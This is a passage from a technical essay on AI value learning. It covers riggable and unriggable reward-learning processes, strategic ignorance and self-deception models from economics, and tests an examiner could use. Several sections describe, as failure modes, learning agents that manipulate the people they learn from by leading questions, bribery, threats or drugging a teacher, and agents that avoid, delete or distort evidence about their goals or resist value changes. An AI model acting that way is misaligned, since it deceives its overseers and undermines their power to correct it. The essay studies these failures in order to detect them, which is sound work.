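where the average runs over what the agent might observe if h is true. If an agent satisfies this and knows that it would hear "the moral option is the hard one", it already expects to do the hard thing, and hearing the sentence costs it nothing. Armstrong argues that an agent that meets the stronger condition, and judges its future acts by its future values, will never choose to avoid free information of any kind.

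He is less sure that anyone can build such an agent. He suggests that the condition may be too strong to be useful, and that designers may have to restrict the facts it covers. The condition is hard to meet because the agent needs a settled view, before it has gathered any evidence, of which goal would be right in every situation it might turn out to be in.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

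Armstrong and colleagues restate these ideas for agents that interact with an environment over many steps. An environment μ fully describes how the world would respond to the agent. In their career example, this includes what each parent would say if asked. The child's learning rule is always to adopt the goal named by the first parent it asks. Whether this is a good way to learn depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

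Suppose first that the parents agree, and that they are equally likely to agree on "banker" or on "doctor". The learning process is then uninfluenceable. This means that some rule P(R | μ) assigns goals to environments, and that the agent learns its goal only by learning which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where h is the agent's complete history.

The process becomes riggable if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". Formally, a process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

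Σ over h of P(h | π) × Σ over R of P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable. When the parents disagree in this way, the expression equals the banker's reward function if the child asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father.

Finally, suppose that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Either parent now has an even chance of saying "banker", so the child cannot push its expected goal in either direction, and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the goal the child learns doesn't depend only on the world. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it also depends on which parent the child asks.

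Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests a parallel with medical trials. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally affects every patient but has no average effect. An unriggable process is like a drug with no average effect, while an uninfluenceable one is like a drug that affects nobody. In the four-way case, asking one parent instead of the other reverses the child's goal in half the worlds, but the reversals cancel out.

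An unriggable learning process is not necessarily harmless. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which side it plays, and its reward function will be to make that side win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it plays. The probability that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent presses the switch, it will always want its opponent to win, and it presses the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

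The chess agent fails Armstrong's stronger condition for the same reason as the agent in the mixed case. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white, and the probability that its goal is a win for white is 1 if it leaves the switch alone and 0 if it presses the switch. The shifts cancel when averaged over both results of the toss, as they did between cake and death. The parents' four-way case also fails once we take as given that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it gives an examiner a way to look for such cases. Because averaging can hide an influence on the goal, the examiner should repeat the calculation separately for each fact that affects how hard the goals are to achieve.

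### Why an unriggable process is fragile

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues' Theorem 4 supplies a partial converse. For any unriggable process ρ there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′, possibly defined on a larger set of environments, under which the agent's observations have the same probabilities and

Σ over R of P(R | h, ρ) R = Σ over R of P(R | h, ρ′) R

for every complete history h. The agent's expected reward depends on nothing else, so the same behaviour is best under both.

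However, the equivalent process may learn about facts that nobody had in mind. Armstrong and colleagues construct one for the four-way case. If both parents would say "banker", the right goal is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. If the parents would disagree, it is an equal mixture of the two. These goals average out to the ones the child adopts, but no designer would have chosen them.

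*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a 2021 post by Armstrong, offers a more intuitive equivalent. A ghost has a fixed opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. With suitable probabilities for the ghost's opinion, everything the child can observe is exactly as likely as it was with two independent parents. The child can distinguish the two stories only if it gets extra information. For example, reading the ghost's diary changes what the child expects to hear from both parents equally, while reading the mother's diary changes only what it expects to hear from her.

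Suppose the mother's diary raises the chance that she will say "banker" from 50% to 80%. Asking her is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 to the child, while asking the father is still worth 5.5. The process has become riggable because the child learned something true. Armstrong concludes that a process that stays unriggable under any extra information must be uninfluenceable. This is close to requiring that expected values stay fixed given every fact. An unriggable process that doesn't meet that requirement is unriggable only because the agent's probabilities happen to balance, and an agent that keeps learning about people will probably upset that balance.

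### Losing on every goal at once

A riggable learner may do worse than a thoughtless one by the standards of every goal it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues define this precisely. Policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to policy π if

R(h) > R(h′)

for every reward function R that the process could settle on, every history h that could follow from π and every history h′ that could follow from π′. No doubt about the goal, and no bad luck, could excuse choosing π′.

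Their Proposition 6 states that if a process is unriggable, the policy that maximises its value never makes such a sacrifice. To sketch the proof, suppose π beats π′ in this way. Then for each R there is a threshold that π always exceeds and π′ never reaches. Neither policy can shift the expected reward function, so the average threshold is the same for both. The value of π is above this average and the value of π′ is below it, so π′ cannot be the best policy.

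Riggable processes lack this protection. Suppose asking the mother scores one point less than asking the father under either goal, and that the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother then scores 9 under the banker goal and 0 under the doctor goal, while asking the father scores 10 and 1, so asking the father is better under both goals. But the child scores itself by the goal it ends up with, which gives it 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father, so it asks the mother.

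Theorem 7 shows that this example is less special than it looks. Let σ be a relabelling of the reward functions that preserves weighted averages. It leaves the questions and answers alone and changes only which goal each answer stands for. The theorem states that

ρ is riggable if and only if, for some σ, the best policy for σ∘ρ sacrifices reward with certainty,

where σ∘ρ is the relabelled process. A riggable process may therefore behave well with its present goals simply because those goals happen not to reward the manipulation. A developer who tests the process with one pair of goals and then reuses it with another cannot rely on the first result.

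### What the trained agents did

In Armstrong and colleagues' grid, the money is one step north of the agent's starting point, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, in 1,000 runs for each setup. The experimenters judged them by treating the mother's answer as always correct. They compared each standard agent with one whose goal was fixed from the start as whatever the mother would say, which is an example of counterfactual learning, one of the remedies for rigging.

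| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its own score | Score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
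| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent takes five moves when one would be enough. It already has all the information it needs, but its learning rule gives full weight to "banker" only after the mother has spoken. Going straight to the money would have been better under either goal, so this is the kind of sacrifice that Theorem 7 describes.

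The second row is the grid version of Cake or Death. If the agent asked the nearer parent and fetched the stethoscope, it would score 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it credits itself with half the value of the money and scores itself 4.9, so it would give up as much as 4.2 to avoid an answer it can predict with certainty. That 4.9 is also the most misleading score in the table, because by the correct standard the agent achieves nothing and is penalized for the move.

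The third row shows the drawback of a process that is unriggable but influenceable. The agent has no favourite answer, but it asks the father because he is closer, and half the time the mother would have disagreed. It scores 5.2 on average when the parents agree and −0.3 when they disagree, which gives 2.45 overall. A design can thus satisfy conservation of expected ethics and still let the agent choose whose opinion counts based on convenience.

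In these runs, ordinary reinforcement learning found such policies without anyone programming the avoidance in. The agents had only 36 possible states, and in two of the four setups the parents' answers never varied, so the agents could easily learn what would happen if they asked. A large system would have to predict people's answers from much messier evidence.

### When refining one's values pays

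London and Mohseni reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with all this. They prove that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. The agent looks more closely at its best available act A and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out, worth u₁ and u₂. If q is the probability of the first way given A, then

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂] = U₀(A),

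where U₀(A) is what the agent thinks A is worth now. The inequality holds because the better of two options beats any average of them unless they are equal, and the agent thinks it possible that they differ.

Suppose the booking agent values "a train" at 7. It then notices that there is an early train and a late one. It expects one to be worth 9 to the traveller and the other 5, but would have to think further to know which is which. Its valuation of "a train" is still 7 on average. After thinking, it can book the better train, which is worth 9. London and Mohseni show that if thinking uses resources and each round brings a smaller gain than the last, the agent should continue until the next round's gain is worth less than the resources it would use.

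The proof assumes that the agent's present valuation of an act equals the valuation it expects to have after thinking more carefully. London and Mohseni call this assumption the refinement reflection principle and compare it to van Fraassen's reflection principle for beliefs, to which Armstrong also relates his condition. A riggable learner can violate the refinement reflection principle. In the original Cake or Death case, the agent now values "cause three deaths" at 1.5 but knows it would value that act at 0 after asking. It values "bake a cake" at 0.5 now and would value that act at 1 after asking. The proof does not apply to this agent, so its refusal to ask is not a counterexample to the theorem.

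The principle also detects the mixed case, which conservation of expected ethics misses. Before the agent hears that the moral option is the hard one, making cake is worth 1 to it: two cakes on average, times a probability of one half that cake is the right goal. Immediately after hearing the sentence, making cake is worth 0.5, because cake now has value only if it is hard to make. The probabilities of the two goals have not moved, but the value of the act has moved in a direction the agent could foresee. An examiner could therefore ask the agent to value each of its options now, and to predict how it will value them after a consultation. (Neither London and Mohseni nor Armstrong applies the principle to these cases.)

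London and Mohseni consider reflection in which an agent spells out commitments it already endorses, and they set aside experiences that transform someone's preferences. It is reasonable to suppose that the principle holds for such an agent, but it holds for a machine that takes its goal from what people tell it only if the designer has made sure of it.

### How often real learning processes pass

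Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can often predict and influence the changes people make. Armstrong suggests that an agent could choose whom to consult, wait until they are tired, or ask a leading question. If the agent generalises from simple examples, it could present whichever version of the trolley problem favours the answer it wants, since many people accept diverting a train towards one person but not pushing someone into its path. A more powerful agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers and supply its own.

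A process can fail even if it looks like textbook Bayesian learning. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) gives the example of an agent that starts with even odds on cake and death and updates on what its programmer says. Armstrong calls this process entirely riggable because the agent can influence what the programmer says.

Making the learning more careful can also make it easier to rig. In *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), an agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If it immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, it cannot steer the result, but it also learns nothing about what people prefer, because the guard is as likely to be lying as not. A more sensible agent would first work out which guard is honest, and adopt that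 guard's answer once it is sure. But if it is nearly sure that the honest guard would say "cake", and death is easier to bring about, it can stop investigating just before it becomes certain. It could also use the delay to force the guard to say "death".

Small additions to an agent's abilities can have the same effect. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that is rewarded for admitting users who know the password to the private part of a forum. The process remains uninfluenceable when the bot can ask users for the password. If it can also send them other messages, it has a reason to tell them the password while nominally asking for it.

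Some designs pass. Rohin Shah, whose exchange with Armstrong prompted *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, defends assistance games, in which an agent tries to maximise a fixed reward function that only the human knows. Shah argues that an agent with the best policy for such a game will not rig its learning relative to the prior the designer gave it. Armstrong agrees, provided that the prior and the updates concern things the agent cannot influence. The designer must do a good deal of work in advance to ensure this. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even the instruction to ask a parent requires the designer to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply to the world.

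An agent that passes the check may still manipulate people, because its goal itself may reward manipulation. Armstrong considers a fixed reward function that rewards operating on a patient if she consents and leaving her alone if she does not. If the operation would do her a lot of good, an agent with this goal will try to talk her into consenting. It behaves just as a rigging agent would, even though its goal never changes and so it is not rigging its learning. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a similar example of an agent that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. Its learning process is unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Armstrong and colleagues note that the same overall reward function can come from a riggable or an unriggable process. An examiner therefore cannot identify a riggable process from the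 agent's overall objective or behaviour alone, and has to inspect how the agent gets from evidence to goals.

Since few practical designs will meet the condition exactly, Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. We can use the two-part formula for the gain from asking to work out how close is close enough. In Cake or Death, a shift of d in the agent's probability for cake changes the value of any act by at most 3d, because the agent can cause at most three deaths. If it can foresee a shift of no more than 0.05, it will give up at most 0.15 to avoid an answer. An agent that could cause three hundred deaths might give up as much as 15 for the same shift, so less drift is tolerable in a more powerful agent. The bound applies only to plain statements about values. In the mixed case, the agent still gives up 0.5 even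 though the probabilities of the goals do not move.

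## Do present values judge future choices?

An agent can pass the previous check and still refuse free information. Its expected belief about its goal may match its present belief, but it may expect to act on the information in a way it now considers wrong. Good's theorem assumes that later choices will serve the preferences the agent has now. If they won't, staying ignorant may be the agent's only way to influence what it does later. Economists call this strategic ignorance and have studied it mainly in people who expect to lack willpower.

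### Ignorance as self-discipline

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model a person who consumes something, such as cigarettes, that affects her later welfare. She doesn't know how large the effect is, but she can find out for free. Her preferences are time-inconsistent, so what she wants now for tomorrow differs from what she will want tomorrow. Carrillo and Mariotti treat her successive selves as players in a game, each choosing what is best for it given how later selves will respond. If she cannot commit to what she will consume and learn later, she may stop learning before she knows the truth. Carrillo and Mariotti also prove that the equilibria in which this happens are better for her selves than the one in which she learns everything.

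Bénabou reduces the problem to three dates. At date 0, a person decides whether to find out the return on a task. At date 1, she decides whether to do the task, and at date 2 she collects the return. She weighs the effort as c when she plans it, but as c/b when it is due, where b is below 1 and lower for a more impatient person.

Suppose c is 1, b is 0.5, and the return is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4. At date 0 she thinks the task is worth doing in either case. At date 1 the effort feels like 2, so she would do the task for a return of 4 but not for 1.5. If she stays uninformed, she expects a return of 2.75 and does the task, which at date 0 is worth 2.75 − 1 = 1.75 to her. If she learns the return, she does the task only when it is 4, which at date 0 is worth 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5, or 0.25 less than staying uninformed.

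The same numbers can apply to a smoker. If she abstains, she gives up pleasure worth 1 and avoids a harm of either 1.5 or 4. She abstains while unsure of the harm, but would smoke if she learned that it was only 1.5. The evidence she avoids is therefore reassuring, so an examiner cannot assume that an agent avoiding evidence is afraid of bad news.

To state the condition generally, let a₁(s) be what the later self will do after signal s, and a₁(∅) what it will do without one. Let U₀ be the value of an act by the present self's standards. The present self declines a free signal when

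Σ over s of P(s) × U₀(a₁(s) | s) < U₀(a₁(∅)).

If the later self always chose the act with the highest U₀ given the signal, Good's theorem would rule this out. So at least one signal must lead the later self to choose an act that the present self would reject even if it knew the signal.

### When ignorance stops paying

Impatience makes ignorance useful only within a certain range. The table keeps the returns at 1.5 and 4 and varies b.

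| b | What the effort feels like | Value if uninformed | Value if informed | Gain from information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patient person works no matter what she learns. At b = 0.3, an uninformed person gives up, so she would work only after good news. In this example, ignorance helps only if b is between about 0.36 and 0.67.

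A pessimistic prior has the same effect as strong impatience. With b at 0.5, suppose the chance of the high return is only 10%. The expected return is then 1.75, but the effort feels like 2, so she gives up unless she hears good news. Finding out is now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, conclude that people with this little confidence will eagerly seek feedback. They also prove that if someone avoids information to protect her confidence, anyone more confident will avoid it too, provided that avoiding it requires no sacrifice. However, the more confident person may sacrifice less to avoid it, because she is less likely to hear bad news. In the example, a person with even odds would sacrifice 0.25, while one who is 90% sure of the high return would sacrifice only 0.05.

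Ignorance also keeps people working on tasks they should abandon. Bénabou and Tirole therefore compare G, the expected gain from dropping tasks that are not worth the effort, with L, the expected loss from dropping worthwhile tasks. A person prefers ignorance when L exceeds G. Suppose the return is 0.5 with probability 0.25, 1.5 with probability 0.25, and 4 with probability 0.5. Then G and L are both 0.125, and full information and no information are each worth 1.5.

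An adviser could do better than either by telling her only whether the return is at least 1.5. If it is, she expects 3.17 and works; if it isn't, she rightly stops. This is worth 1.625. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* (2022) proves more generally that, for impatient consumers facing an uncertain risk, the best warning is a simple recommendation to abstain whenever the risk is above some cutoff. If the consumers are more impatient, the adviser must set a higher cutoff, or the warning will not persuade them. In the example, a person with b = 0.3 would not work for an expected return of 3.17, so the adviser could motivate her only by telling her when the return is 4.

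Declining information once may not be enough to protect the date-0 plan. In the original example, suppose the person could still find out the return at date 1. The effort then feels like 2, so looking is worth 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1 to her, while working uninformed is worth 0.75. She would look, and the plan would fail. Carrillo and Mariotti's person can always keep learning, but she holds back because her later selves would inherit what she learns. An agent without that reason to hold back would have to make the information unavailable. An examiner should therefore look for destroyed records and closed channels as well as unasked questions. Bénabou and Tirole explain self-handicapping in a similar way, citing experiments in which people with fragile confidence chose to take performance-impairing drugs before an intelligence test, which made the result uninformative.

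If the person can bind herself to a plan, she no longer needs to stay ignorant. Suppose she commits at date 0 to work whenever the return exceeds 1. In the original example, she can learn the return and still get 1.75, the same as if she had stayed ignorant. With the three possible returns, she gets 1.625 with commitment and full information, compared with 1.5 if she stays ignorant.

### What people do in experiments

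Huck, Szech and Wenner (2025), in *More effort with less pay*, studied information avoidance among 238 people in a Berlin laboratory. Participants had an hour to type strings of 60 characters backwards. In three of the four groups, each participant's rate per correct string was either 1 euro or 0.10 euros, with equal probability. One group learned their rate before starting, another learned it only at the end, and a third group, of 95 people, could choose between the two.

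Among people who had to learn their pay rate first, those on the high rate solved 26.2 strings on average and those on the low rate 20.7, so pay affected effort. Yet 30 of the 95 people with a choice preferred not to know their rate. They solved 30 strings on average, compared with 21.3 for those who looked. The groups without a choice showed a similar difference, with 28.0 strings for the uninformed and 23.4 for the informed. Ignorance itself therefore seems to have increased effort, so the difference is probably not just due to more motivated people choosing ignorance.

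Huck and colleagues used the fourth group to test whether self-discipline was the reason. In the self-control model, uninformed people work as hard as they would for the average rate, so a known rate of 0.55 euros should motivate people equally well. The 47 people who received that rate averaged 24.7 strings, while all those with an unknown rate averaged 28.8. Huck and colleagues infer that the uninformed participants were too optimistic about their pay. In a later group, people with a known rate of 0.80 euros averaged 27.9, close to the uninformed result. Of the 30 who had chosen ignorance, 7 said that they wanted to stay motivated, and 8 that they wanted to avoid stress or pressure.

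The experiment is a limited test of self-discipline because participants chose just before they had to work. The effort may already have felt more unpleasant than it would have in advance, although they still had the rest of the hour's work to plan for. Even so, the results favour optimism over the self-control model. A Bayesian learner could not motivate itself through optimism, because its average belief would stay at the true odds.

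Ignorance can also help the impatient self. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, Thunström, Nordström and colleagues (2016) offered people restaurant-style meals and free calorie information. 58% ignored the information, which led at-risk participants to eat significantly more calories. In their model, people who dislike guilt avoid learning about future harm so that they can enjoy themselves now. *Strategic ignorance of health risk* suggests that the same motive may explain why calorie labels on menus have had little effect. These diners stayed ignorant to indulge, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's smoker does so to abstain. Since both refuse information, an examiner needs to see what the agent does afterwards to tell the two motives apart.

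### Naive Cake or Death

A learning agent can avoid a question simply because it judges its later acts by its present values. Armstrong calls this naive Cake or Death. The agent has the same goals, odds and options as in the earlier version, but it thinks the two answers are equally likely, so it satisfies conservation of expected ethics.

The agent correctly predicts that it will follow whatever answer it hears. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5. So the agent does not ask, and it would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid hearing the answer.

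An agent that used the values it will hold after the answer would count the cake as 1 and the deaths as 3. *Cake, or death!* shows that asking is then worth 2, more than the 1.5 from not asking, so this agent asks.

The fault comes from a small change in the formula. A standard learner weights each reward function by P(R | h), where the history h includes the answer. The naive agent instead uses P(R | e, a), where e is the evidence it already has and a is the act it is considering, so the weight is the same whatever the answer turns out to be. Armstrong says the problem arose from a common way of writing the objective, and that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

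An agent with this fault can never expect to gain from learning its goal. It will do different things after different answers, but it scores all of them by the same present values, and the average score of several acts cannot exceed the score of the best one:

Σ over s of P(s) × U₀(a₁(s)) ≤ max over a of U₀(a).

This is almost the reverse of Good's theorem. The table applies it to the booking agent, which assigns a 60% probability to the traveller caring about speed.

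| How often the answer is right | Value by the agent's present belief | Value by its belief after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No question asked | 7 | 7 |
| 60% | 7 | 7 |
| 80% | 5.1 | 8 |
| 100% | 5.2 | 10 |

If the answer is truthful, the agent will book the flight 60% of the time and the coach 40% of the time. Under its present belief, these are worth 6 and 4, so asking is worth 5.2, and the agent would give up as much as 1.8 to keep booking the train. It fails the test based on Blackwell's theorem because it would avoid the truthful answer but would not mind hearing the 60% answer, which never changes the booking.

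The agent still values ordinary facts. If it learned that the airline had cancelled the flight, it would revise its prediction of what booking the flight would achieve, and it would choose better as a result. An agent that readily looks up facts but avoids questions about its goal may therefore have this fault. (This pattern and the inequality are inferences from Armstrong's formula.)

The fault is harder to see when the possible goals are equally easy to satisfy. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The designer has made the drone's goal depend on where the customer is, which the drone can find out with a little effort. Both destinations are equally good by the drone's present values, so it has no reason to check. It would not avoid learning the answer, but it would make no effort to do so.

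A designer can remove the fault by giving the agent a single fixed reward function that already contains the uncertainty. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* describes how to do this for two goals u and v. The combined reward is

w = I_u × u + I_v × v,

where I_u is 1 if u is the right goal and 0 otherwise, and I_u + I_v = 1. Finding out which goal is right is then like finding out any other fact. However, the combined function doesn't prevent the sophisticated version of the problem, in which the agent can predict or influence what people will say.

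### Impatience and changing goals

The impatient person and the naive agent both expect to do something later that they now regard as a mistake. They differ in whether they would still object if they took the answer into account. If the impatient person learns that the return is 1.5, she still objects to quitting, because by her date-0 standards working is worth 0.5 and quitting is worth nothing. Her later self has the same information but weighs the effort differently.

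Now suppose the naive agent assumes that the right answer is "cake". One cake is then worth 1 and three deaths are worth nothing, so the agent has no reason left to object to baking a cake. Its later self will have a different goal because it has learned something, but the naive agent counts the change against asking and ignores the reason for it. An examiner can check for this by asking an agent how it would value its later act, assuming the answer is correct.

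Commitment also separates the two cases. Once the person can bind herself to work, she has no reason to avoid information and can use it to drop hopeless tasks. Suppose the naive agent can bind itself to cause three deaths whatever it hears. Asking is then worth 1.5, the same as not asking, so the agent no longer avoids the question. But it gains nothing from the answer, which it has committed to ignore. Offering commitment can therefore show that an agent was avoiding its own later choices, without making the agent better at learning its goal.

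The naive agent would also be indifferent to asking if it mistakenly expected to keep its present values. It avoids the question only because it can predict that the answer will change what it does. A designer might therefore see no avoidance in an early version of a system and then find it in a later version that predicts its own behaviour better. (The comparison between the two cases, and the tests that follow from it, are inferences.)

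Machines can also have something like human impatience, because an agent that cannot plan to the end of a long task may look only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that an agent that looks N steps ahead will want to change itself to look only N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on. Otherwise its later selves will care about consequences that it now ignores. A commenter on the post compares this agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. He takes out a loan that he won't have to repay until after that, and spends the money on pleasure. But in two years he will care about the repayment, and the worry will spoil his plan. He would do better by his present standards if he could prevent that worry, for example by hiding the repayment date from his later self. An agent that plans like this could therefore have a motive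 for strategic ignorance even if its goal never changed.

### When an agent should resist new values

Judging later acts by later values is not always safe. If an intruder replaced the agent's goal with an easier one, an agent that judged only by its later values would count the change as an improvement. Armstrong says designers would not want an agent to accept illegitimate changes to its values. His proposal, value-change indifference, applies only to updates the designers have programmed the agent to accept.

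A commenter on *Value learners & wireheading* observes that we call an agent's efforts to restrain its later self "forward thinking" when we approve of its earlier values and "self-sabotage" when we don't. A useful criterion should not depend on which values the examiner prefers.

Skyrms's discussion of Ulysses and the sirens suggests a test. Before receiving a message, the agent can ask how likely each goal would be, given that it received that message. If the answer matches the belief the message would produce, the agent has no reason to resist. Suppose an operator will say "cake" only if cake is the right goal. The agent's probability for cake given that reply is already 1, so it has no good reason to avoid hearing it. Now suppose an intruder will write "cake" into the agent's memory whichever goal is right. The probability for cake given that intrusion is still 0.5. By the agent's present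 odds, its altered self would bake one cake, worth 0.5, when it could have caused three deaths, worth 1.5. The agent is therefore right to give up as much as 1 to keep the intruder out.

This criterion relies on the agent's own view of its sources, which may be wrong or self-serving. An examiner can test that view by varying a source's reliability. An agent guarding against bad evidence should be more willing to consult a source as it becomes more accurate. The naive booking agent does the opposite when it prefers the 60% answer to the truthful one. An agent should also apply the same standard of reliability whichever goal the source is likely to support. If it requires more proof only when the answer would make its work harder, it is probably avoiding an inconvenient goal.

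A person may be entitled to change the goal without giving evidence that the old one was mistaken, so reliability does not settle every case. If the traveller cared about speed yesterday but has changed her mind and wants to save money today, the agent's earlier belief was correct, but it should now follow her new instruction and book the coach. A designer therefore has to specify whose changes of mind the agent must accept, as well as which sources it should believe.

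## Can the agent distort evidence it has already seen?

An agent that cannot avoid evidence may still be able to discount, forget or delete it. Participants in the Huntington's disease study could not avoid their own symptoms, yet their estimates of their risk barely changed. To look for the same failure in a learning agent, an examiner needs to know which beliefs the agent could hold given its evidence, and whether it would gain by holding one that the evidence doesn't support.

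Self-deception sounds impossible, because the deceiver would have to know the truth and not know it. Bénabou and Tirole remove the paradox by separating the two over time: an earlier self sees the evidence and influences what a later self will remember. Designers often divide a machine in a similar way, with one process that collects and stores evidence and another that computes beliefs from whatever is in the store. (The comparison with machines is an inference.)

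### Trading accuracy for optimism

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, ask which beliefs would be best for a person who enjoys looking forward to good outcomes but also acts on what she believes. Her optimal expectations are the subjective probabilities that maximise

W = E[(1/T) × Σ over t of Êₜ[U]],

where U is her lifetime utility, T is the number of periods, Êₜ is her own expectation at time t, and E is the expectation under the true probabilities. Optimism raises Êₜ, but it also changes what she does, and the true probabilities determine how that turns out.

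Brunnermeier and Parker find that a little optimism typically makes a person better off. Suppose that if she overstates her chances by d, she gains 0.2d in enjoyment and loses d² through worse decisions. The loss is tiny when d is small, because small departures from the best choice do little harm. She does best with d = 0.1. If mistakes were ten times as harmful, she would do best with d = 0.01. A bias of this kind should therefore shrink when errors become more harmful, and an examiner can check whether it does.

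The bias can run in different directions in different people. In one example, investors with identical tastes and information trade an asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of them put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the rest put it at 38% and bet against it. Nobody holds the correct belief, but the average belief is about 72%, which is close to correct. An examiner who averaged the beliefs of many copies of an agent could therefore miss this kind of distortion.

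These people don't know that they are biased, but they can't believe that something impossible will happen. For example, someone who overestimates her lottery ticket's chance of winning still can't expect to win a lottery she hasn't entered.

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, charge a person directly for departing from the evidence. If γ̄(ω) is the objective probability of state ω, she chooses the belief γ that maximises

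Σ γ(ω) u(ω) − (1/θ) × Σ γ(ω) ln(γ(ω)/γ̄(ω)).

The first sum is her expected utility under the belief she chooses. The second measures how far that belief is from the objective one, and θ measures how easily she can distort her belief. She chooses γ(ω) proportional to γ̄(ω) × exp(θu(ω)), which raises the probability of pleasant states and leaves impossible ones at zero.

Suppose she can do a chore now at a cost of 1, or put it off until tomorrow, when she is equally likely to be free or busy. The chore will cost 0.5 if she is free and 2 if she is busy. Delay costs 1.25 on average, so she should do the chore now. But if θ is 1, she persuades herself that she has an 82% chance of being free. Delay then seems to cost only 0.77, so she puts the chore off.

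In a second version of the model, the agent distorts its estimate of how reliable each new signal is, instead of distorting its overall belief. It then combines the signal with its prior exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so an examiner who checked only the arithmetic would find no mistake. To detect the distortion, the examiner would have to compare the reliability the agent assigns to its sources with how often those sources have been right.

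### Forgetting bad news

In Bénabou and Tirole's model of selective memory, a person receives bad news with probability 1 − q and otherwise hears nothing, which counts as good news. She can influence the probability m that she will later recall bad news, but she cannot invent a memory. When she later recalls nothing bad, either there was no bad news or she has forgotten it. Her belief that the news was good is then

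q / (q + x(1 − q)(1 − m)),

where x, between 0 and 1, is her awareness of her own forgetting. (Bénabou and Tirole write λ for m and π for x.) With full awareness this is Bayes' rule. With none, she takes a clean memory as proof that all is well. The table shows the results when q and m are both 0.5, so that she recalls nothing bad 75% of the time.

| Awareness x | Belief in good news when she recalls nothing bad | Average belief |
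|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A fully aware person can be too optimistic on a particular occasion, but her average belief stays at 0.5. A less aware person's average belief drifts upwards, which violates the requirement that her expected future belief equal her present belief.

The impatient person's task was equally likely to return 1.5 or 4. The effort feels like 2 when it is due, so she would quit if she knew that the return was 1.5, and this gives her a reason to forget that news. If she can forget it freely, she works either way. Even if she is fully aware that she forgets bad news, she then expects a return of 2.75, the same as if she had never looked, and this still exceeds the effort of 2.

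Forgetting can also backfire. Suppose the chance of the high return is only 10%. With an honest memory, she works after good news and quits after bad news, which is worth 0.3 to her before she hears the news. If she can forget bad news, she will always want to. But if she is fully aware of this, she will distrust a memory that contains no bad news, expect a return of at most 1.75, and never work. Bénabou and Tirole compare such a person to a ruler who cannot trust good news because his entourage is afraid to bring him bad news. If she were unaware of her forgetting, she would always work, which is worth 0.75. An agent may therefore do better by its own standards when it understands itself less.

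Habits of memory can also sustain themselves. Bénabou and Tirole show that the same moderately impatient person may settle into either honesty or denial. If she usually censors bad news, she gives little weight to the fact that she remembers none, so censoring once more is unlikely to make her overconfident. But if she usually remembers faithfully, she trusts a memory that contains no bad news, and hiding some could push her into tasks she should drop.

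### Which beliefs can the agent reach?

These models differ in how far a person can depart from the evidence. Deimen and Rivera Mora put these limits into a single framework. An agent's first self observes a signal and updates by Bayes' rule to a belief μ. It then chooses a belief for the second self from a set B(μ), called the reasoning constraint. The second self accepts that belief without question and picks the act that is best given that belief. The first self evaluates the result using μ. Both selves care about the outcome and about the second self's belief.

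An unconstrained agent can choose any belief, while a Bayesian agent can choose only μ. Between these extremes, a "deductive" agent, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, can choose any belief that gives no weight to what the evidence has ruled out.

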